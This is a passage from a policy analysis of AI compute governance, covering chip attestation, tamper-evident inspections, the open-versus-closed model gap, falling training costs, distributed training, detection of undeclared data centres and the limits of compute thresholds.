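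The chain of signatures could therefore enforce the rule about T against a small company that builds a product on someone else's model. It would need working attestation to bind a company that runs its own servers, and it would not be enough to bind a government.

### Whose keys, and against what attacks

Each H100 signs its attestations with a key that Nvidia builds into the chip, and Nvidia also signs the basic software that the chip will accept when it starts. A sealed environment on the server's main processor verifies the attestation, so a customer may have to trust that processor's manufacturer too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that the hardware vendor usually decides which software to approve, though it may be possible to give this power to a checker that both sides have chosen.

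Nvidia designed the H100's protections for cloud computing, where customers share machines and want to keep their data from one another and from the cloud company. According to a RAND report that Ansari quotes, these features "do not protect the operation of the GPU itself from physical attack". Other trusted hardware generally also leaves physical attacks out of its threat model, the list of attacks it should withstand. That may be reasonable for a bank that trusts its cloud company to guard the building, but it is a serious gap when the building's owner is the suspect and can keep the chips for years. Researchers with physical access have defeated current trusted hardware.

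Chip companies could do more to find weaknesses before attackers do. Hardware security academics told Baker and colleagues that companies rarely ask leading research laboratories to attack their products. Companies that pay outsiders to report flaws rarely offer more than $100,000, even for a critical one, while RAND, in its scale for weight security, assumes that a state might spend $10 million on a routine operation. But security can improve. In the early 2010s people commonly bypassed the software restrictions on iPhones, but by 2024 the publicly known methods worked only on phones that had not been updated for several years.

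Even a perfectly secure American chip might not satisfy China. To accept its attestation, Chinese inspectors would have to believe that Nvidia had not kept a copy of the key, hidden a flaw in the design or approved special software for the American government. American inspectors would have the same doubts about a chip from Huawei, which has also built sealed environments or announced plans to build them.

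If the same hardware can switch a chip off, governments also object that the country controlling the keys could threaten another country's economy. Petrie and colleagues, who proposed FlexHEG, a separate processor that guards an AI chip, concede that fully automatic compliance checks on the chip are unlikely to be feasible, partly because countries would see them as a violation of sovereignty.

### Evidence of tampering instead of perfect protection

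Ansari's tamper-evident standard for chips is meant for states. It requires only that an attack leave marks inspectors can find. For companies and well-funded private groups, it is enough if cheating costs more than complying.

The IAEA's nuclear inspections are the model for this standard. The agency compares countries' accounts of their nuclear material with what inspectors find, and uses cameras, environmental samples and satellite images to look for discrepancies. It relies on the consent of the countries it inspects and can't shut down a reactor remotely. For AI chips, Ansari suggests that inspectors could look for damage, cut open a sample of chips and check for inconsistencies in a register of who holds the chips.

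Sampling suits this standard because large-scale cheating requires many chips. If a state had tampered with 200 of the 10,000 chips in a data centre, inspectors who examined 150 at random would have about a 95 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If the state had tampered with only ten, the chance would be about 14 per cent, but ten chips can't train a leading model. Someone with one stolen key could still sign any number of false statements, so checkers would also have to watch for reports that attribute more work to a chip than a single chip can do.

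For the rule about T, the main weakness of this standard is delay. If inspectors visit once a year, the public might use an untested model for months before anyone finds a broken seal. The threat of discovery may deter a government that cares about keeping the agreement, but it won't stop one willing to be caught. Inspectors also can't rely on broken seals to find a back door added at the factory, because every chip from that production run would look the same. They would need to compare the chips with a trusted design.

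Evidence of tampering can also be ambiguous, since a technician might break a seal by accident. Baker and colleagues suggest responding in stages. The checker could ask for an explanation, investigate, demand closer inspection of that site, and then call for a temporary shutdown or a partial penalty. If a country refused to cooperate, the others could presume it had broken the agreement, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

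### How much extra checks help

Because each check has weaknesses, the usual answer is to use several, which is why Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification. Suppose a regulator uses attestation, re-runs a sample of answers and encourages staff to report breaches, and each check misses 30 per cent of breaches. If the misses are independent, all three checks miss the same breach only 2.7 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

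Now suppose the regulator instead uses an attestation of the model, a signed location report and a signed log, all of which depend on the same manufacturer's key. If the 30 per cent of breaches that each check misses are the ones in which the cheat has compromised that key, the three checks together still miss 30 per cent, because they all miss the same breaches.

Real checks will probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose the cheat has the shared key in 10 of every 100 breaches, so all three checks miss those 10. Each check also misses 20 of the other 90 breaches, independently of the other two checks. Each check still misses 30 breaches in 100, but the three together miss about 11, about four times as many as if they were fully independent.

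The number of organisations doing the checking can therefore overstate the protection. If ten regulators all verify the same Nvidia signature, they protect against a corrupt regulator but not against a stolen signing key. Re-running answers doesn't depend on the operator's chip, but it requires the right weights and a trustworthy computer. Staff reports require neither, so they add more protection than an eleventh regulator checking the same signature would.

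### Open designs, shared devices and staff reports

One way to reduce dependence on manufacturers is to publish the design of the part of the chip that holds the keys and checks the software at start-up. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs of this kind, and Petrie and colleagues recommend them for FlexHEG. Anyone can look for flaws in an open design, but somebody also has to scan finished chips and compare them with the plans to confirm that the factory followed it. In 2025 Baker and colleagues still listed that comparison as a research problem. Petrie and colleagues think a version of FlexHEG is feasible, but expect that strong physical security could take several years.

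Several governments could also share control of the keys, so that a large training run could start only when all or most of them had signed. Ansari rates this as speculative, because nobody has built a prototype or settled what happens when one government doesn't answer. The rule about T could use a simpler version without new chips. If a release required signatures from evaluators in three countries, no single evaluator could approve a dangerous model.

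Another approach is to leave the AI chips alone and monitor them with separate devices that both sides have inspected. Baker and colleagues propose that all countries use the same simple, published design. The host country would scan the devices, take some apart to look for spying equipment and limit what the rest could transmit. The checking country would put them in enclosures that show tampering and inspect a random sample later. It could analyse the data on computers that it supplied and secured, while the host controlled the surrounding room and everything that left it.

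Many of these devices didn't exist in mid-2025, and nobody had thoroughly tested the technical methods against determined cheats. Some of the simpler technology is already used for evaluations. Britain's AI Security Institute has run a pilot with Anthropic and OpenMined that used sealed environments to keep safety tests confidential. The pilot is evidence that a developer and a government can cooperate on such tests, but not that the hardware would withstand a hostile state.

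Staff reporting is the check closest to ready because it needs no new hardware. It could also expose lies that signatures cannot detect, such as a developer giving the evaluator a different model from the one it plans to sell. It works less well when few people know the secret. If each of them had an independent 3 per cent chance of reporting it, a secret shared by 100 people would come out about 95 per cent of the time, but one shared by five people only about 14 per cent. Nobody knows the true chance of reporting, and it would probably be lower in a country where people risk prison for reporting a state project.

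## Do chips and weights get harder to govern as AI gets cheaper?

Falling costs make it harder to govern AI through chips and weights. Each year, developers can reach a given level of ability with less computation. A project that needs fewer chips usually needs fewer people as well, which makes it easier to keep secret. Someone who copies a finished model doesn't have to train one at all.

### From a copied file to a model nobody oversees

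The case against relying on chips and weights goes like this:

1. Once a model's weights are public or stolen, people can copy them without limit, and nobody can get the copies back.
2. Running a copy takes far fewer chips than training the model did.
3. Whoever has a copy and enough chips is the operator. No provider can filter the answers or close the account, and nobody else has to test the model after its new owner changes it.

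A set of chips that can run a large AI model can be far too small to train one in a practical amount of time. Kimi K3, an open model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, is a file of about 1.56 terabytes, and Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* gives a recommended setup of 64 or more AI chips to run it. Sixty-four H100 chips would need about seven years to do the training that went into Kimi K2.5, an earlier model in the series.

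At $40,000 a chip, 64 chips would still cost about $2.6 million, so most people who download Kimi K3 can't run it. In an assessment by Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, the best open model that fitted on one server scored 10 points below the top, and the best on a single chip scored 23 points below. But small models catch up. In August 2025, a study listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* found that models small enough for consumer graphics cards matched the leading models of a year earlier or less. (Epoch AI is a research organisation that measures trends in AI.)

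The third step has an exception, because a bank can still refuse an agent that has no valid credential. Credential checks don't help against an agent that looks for flaws in other people's software. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at roughly $1,000 per release.

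### How far open models trail closed ones

The engineer Sebastian Raschka measures how long each open model trailed the first closed model to reach the same score. The lag is mostly two to six months, according to HeadTopics' *中国企業主導のオープンソースAI、プロプライエタリ型と性能差は？*, a Japanese news summary from December 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro came out 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1, the closed model it matched. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open model had appeared.

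The gap between open and closed models seems to be longer for hacking. In October 2026, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated the gap at four to seven months that summer, down from six to ten, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*. CAISI, the American government's testing centre, judged that the previous version, GLM-5.2, was probably the best open model at hacking when it came out, but still significantly behind the strongest closed American models.

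Epoch AI found that the average lag in general ability from January to May 2026 was four months, or 8 points on its Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale. In October 2025 it had measured three months and 7 points, so the gap hasn't been closing steadily. The months and points don't quite match, because the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, and at that rate 8 points would take nearly seven months. Individual scores are uncertain by several points, which is enough to change the measured lag by months.

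These figures may also understate how far open models lag. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and concluded that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. A four-month gap would then be nearly eight months. The analysis adds that badly configured hosting may have lowered some open models' scores on the private tests.

So if OpenAI or Anthropic restricts access to a dangerous ability, an open model may well offer it within about four to eight months. Britain's AISI describes this interval as time to prepare, when defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses. The Firefox result shows that they also have to deliver the fixes quickly, since a published fix can reveal the flaw. Official reviews may not catch the open model. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports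 that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models left out open ones as of August 2026.

### How much computation a given ability takes

Copying explains how people get models that someone else trained. The cost of training a new one is falling too, though estimates of the rate differ enormously. These figures come from the table that Epoch AI published with its May 2026 analysis:

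| Model | Released | Training computation (FLOP) | Score on Epoch's index |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (updated) | May 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 142 |
| Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10^26 | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 146 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 5.8 × 10^24 | 148 |

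DeepSeek-V3.2 used a fifth of GPT-4's computation and scored 20 points higher. The computation needed to match GPT-4 therefore fell at least fivefold in under three years, and probably by much more.

Other pairs give very different rates. DeepSeek-R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet three months later with an eighth of the computation, and Kimi K2.5 slightly outperformed Grok 4 within seven months with about an 86th. The whole field can't be improving eightfold every three months. These pairs mostly compare a developer that uses computation sparingly with one that uses a lot of it. Epoch also labels its estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 as speculative.

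Some frugal developers may also have benefited from computation done by others. Hindustan Times' *America's AI labs are under threat from cheap Chinese rivals* mentions complaints that Chinese laboratories train their models on the answers of American models, a method called distillation. A distilled model's computation total leaves out what was used to train the original model, so it understates how much would be needed to start from scratch.

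In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Anson Ho and colleagues used a longer record, from 2012 to 2023, to estimate that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, the computation needed falls 23-fold over three years. The ends of the range give falls of about 6-fold and almost 150-fold.

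The price of running a model has also dropped. According to Mozilla's figures in Business Standard's *Open models match closed AI, but deployment remains real hurdle*, output of GPT-4's quality cost about $20 per million tokens three years ago and costs about $0.40 now. That 50-fold drop reflects better chips and more competition as well as more efficient models, so it doesn't measure how much less computation is needed.

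Chip controls may have contributed to the fall in AI costs. Hindustan Times reports that Chinese laboratories focused on efficient models partly because American restrictions made computing power hard to get. If so, the controls slowed these laboratories but also led them to build models that need fewer chips, which they then released publicly.

### Training across scattered sites

A developer who can't hide a large cluster might try to train on many small ones. The obstacle is the amount of data the chips have to exchange. For a model with 72 billion 16-bit weights, sending one round of adjustments over a 1-gigabit-per-second internet connection would take 19 minutes, while a training step may last only seconds.

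Newer methods let each site train its own copy for a while before the sites combine their changes. The sites training INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion weights, did this only once every 38 minutes, according to Ansari. Hu and Rong describe two larger projects that followed. INTELLECT-2, with 32 billion weights, used scattered computers for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model learns by practising tasks. Covenant-72B is stronger evidence because its participants did the initial training, which usually takes most of the computation, over the public internet without having to trust one another.

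Even so, Covenant-72B is far from the frontier in size. Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so a model with 72 billion weights would need about 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train on a trillion tokens. This is about a thirteenth of the estimated training compute for Kimi K2.5 and less than a hundredth of that for GPT-5. Kryś and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, consider it unclear whether scattered training can keep up with the best models.

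Distributed training can cause trouble for a regulator even if it lags behind centralized training. A RAND analysis notes that a developer could, in theory, have split the 5.8 × 10^23 operations behind BLOOM into 58 pieces of 10^22 each. If the cloud companies didn't compare records, each would see only a small customer. The internet scholar Milton Mueller argues that AI is just distributed computing, so governing it as a general capability would require total control of the world's computers. Ansari calls this the strongest sceptical position and thinks that large training runs could stop being physically detectable within a decade.

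### Finding chips that nobody declared

Koopmanschap and Barten ask at what facility size an international agreement would stop being enforceable. They divide enforcement into three problems for inspectors: preventing rule violations on monitored chips, ensuring that new chips go to monitored sites, and finding existing chips that nobody declared.

Methods for governing monitored chips will probably keep working as the amount of computation needed for a violation falls. Inspectors know where each chip is and can cut the power if all else fails. Monitoring will become more expensive because more sites will need watching, but each chip will be no harder to watch. Governments could also track or halt the production of new chips while so few factories can make them. A secret factory for leading AI chips would be too large and complex to hide today.

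Inspectors don't know where to look for undeclared chips, and a smaller facility leaves fewer clues. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's account with the time each facility would need to match Kimi K2.5's training if the facility's chips ran at 40 per cent of peak speed.

| H100s or equivalent | Power | What outsiders could see | Time to match Kimi K2.5's training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large water chillers, unusual on so small a building | 17 days |
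| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital or supermarket | 5½ months |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 4½ years |

The estimate that satellites can detect data centres only above roughly 10 MW comes from a single open study by Joshua Clymer. His image classifier found every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies may do better with sharper pictures. Still, the limit has a physical basis, because cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW, and smaller data centres therefore lack the feature that best identifies a data centre.

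Electricity records have a similar weakness. A data centre draws nearly constant power, but so do smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines. The world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW. The United States alone has millions of businesses whose electricity use could resemble that of the smallest data centres. Inspectors would also need the power company's cooperation, and an operator with its own generator wouldn't appear in the records. Sensors that detect vibration from cooling equipment can help confirm a suspected underground site, but someone has to place them nearby first.

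Sales records, building permits and informants fill part of the gap. Epoch AI's researchers traced 78 per cent of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips (15.7 million) to the companies that owned them, but matched only 15 per cent (about 3 million) to a particular building. A determined search could locate more, because the researchers looked only for large facilities they could confirm from public sources. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips to an owner, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for.

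Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that deliberate concealment could hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though they consider the upper end difficult. They say that what concealment could achieve is very uncertain and needs more study. They also leave out consumer graphics cards and how rival governments would confirm each other's enforcement.

Some proposed treaties would be much harder for inspectors to verify than others. Two of the drafts that Koopmanschap and Barten compare would ban training above 10^27 FLOP. Reaching that limit would take 10,000 H100s about eight years, so a violator would need a far larger and more visible site. But the limit is more than 100 times the compute used to train the open model Kimi K2.5. A stricter draft by Aaron Scher and colleagues would ban training above 10^24 FLOP and monitor clusters larger than 16 H100s. A facility with 1,000 H100s, probably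 too small for satellites to identify, could break that ban in a month. Outsiders therefore can't reliably detect violations of a limit low enough to cover today's open models.

The analysis gives one reason to start tracking chips early. If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Every year without tracking adds to the number they would have to find.

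### What training thresholds miss

Laws with training thresholds can also miss more capable models, even when developers report honestly. Epoch's estimates put GPT-4, from 2023, above the EU's threshold of 10^25, and DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5 below it, although both score at least 20 points higher than GPT-4. The automatic presumption of systemic risk would therefore apply only to GPT-4, though the European Commission can designate a model below the threshold on other grounds.

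The computer scientist Sara Hooker, quoted by Ansari, argues that such thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She says the relationship between computation and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, partly because extra computation during use can make models more capable.

Pistillo and Villalobos describe how a developer could exploit this. It could train a "teacher" model above the threshold, keep it private, and distil it into a smaller model below the threshold to sell. Fine-tuning is another route. It typically takes less than 1 per cent of the original computation, and they think it is too widespread for regulators to track. Z.ai has since attributed every improvement in GLM-5.3 to further training on GLM-5.2's existing base model, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026).

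Lowering the threshold would catch more of these models, but also many university and business projects that pose little danger. If the threshold stays fixed, it will soon cover ordinary products, because the computation used to train leading models has doubled about every six months. Erben and colleagues have recommended raising the EU's figure to 10^26 and reviewing it regularly. Defenders of thresholds mostly see them as a first filter to use alongside tests of what models can do, and Ansari accepts them on those terms. The evidence supports that role, but falling below the threshold is little indication of whether a model is safe.

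### What chip rules can still achieve

Researchers who favour compute governance accept much of this. Sastry and colleagues, whose work Ansari cites, acknowledge that a given level of performance becomes somewhat less governable each year. They reply that the most capable model at any time still takes an enormous amount of computation, because leading developers use each gain in efficiency to train something better. Epoch estimates that 1,000 H100s would need more than five years to do GPT-5's training, and 10,000 would need over six months. Grok 4's training would have taken 100,000 of them nearly five months, and sites of that size are hard to hide.

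Chip rules can therefore delay the spread of dangerous models, and the length of the delay depends on which step they target. Suppose a government lets a company train a dangerous model but makes it restrict access. Open developers may catch up within months, so the restriction works for about that long. If the government instead uses control over chips to postpone the training run by a year, it may postpone the open copy as well, particularly if open developers learn from the leading model's answers. But this works only if every country with enough chips to train such a model goes along with the delay.

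The number of chips also limits what people can do with a copied model. One person with 64 chips can run Kimi K3, but a company serving it to millions of people would need a data centre that inspectors could find. This limit helps against large-scale commercial evasion, but less against a small group that needs only a few successful attacks.

### How long the chips would take

The most ambitious chip rules rely on hardware that doesn't exist yet, such as on-chip meters. Aarne and colleagues, cited by Ansari, estimate that this hardware would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to spread. If work began in January 2027, meters would be in wide enough use sometime between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Until then, owners could keep using older chips without meters, including the millions already installed.

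Governments can require meters only while a few companies under their influence make the chips. As of 2023, only TSMC, Samsung and Intel could make the most advanced processors. Assessments of China's progress differ widely. In Ansari's review, Shrivastava describes Chinese manufacturing as generations behind in key areas and Belfield thinks independence is years if not decades away, while Cheung reports that Chinese chips are approaching recent Western designs. Koopmanschap and Barten don't expect production to spread out in the coming years, but that is a weaker claim than saying it will stay concentrated until 2035. A game-theoretic study by Yoon and colleagues found that very strict export controls can speed up the development of a rival's own chip industry.

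Even if the meters arrived on time, efficiency gains could make them less useful. If the computation needed for a given ability kept halving every eight months, it would fall about 300-fold by mid-2032. Training a model as capable as GPT-5 would then take about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, less than BLOOM used in 2022, and 1,000 H100s could do it in under a week. If the computation halved every 14 months instead, it would fall 26-fold, and the same 1,000 chips would need about ten weeks. Nobody knows whether either rate will last that long, but in both cases a facility too small for satellites to identify could train a model as capable as today's leading ones.

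On-chip meters are therefore a poor way to stop people from getting today's AI abilities, but a better way to verify the largest training runs of the 2030s. For the next few years, governments would gain more from measures that work with existing chips, such as registries, location checks and inspections. These measures would also leave fewer hidden chips to find under a later agreement.

### What would change the balance

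The case for chip rules would be stronger if open models fell further behind on private tests while the largest training runs spread across scattered sites stayed near 10^23 or 10^24 FLOP. Supporters could also test detection by having one agency hide 1,000 working chips in an ordinary building and another search for them without being told the region. If the searchers repeatedly found the chips, that would undermine the claim that small sites are practically undetectable.

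The sceptics' case would be stronger if a model trained across scattered sites was only a few months behind the best closed model. It would also be stronger if a developer matched the leaders with less than 10^25 FLOP and could show that it hadn't trained on their models' outputs, because slowing the leaders would then have little effect on everyone else. Large-scale production of competitive chips in China would weaken chip rules most directly. New chips could then reach undeclared sites every year, so governments would have to keep repeating a search that Koopmanschap and Barten hoped they would need to do only once.
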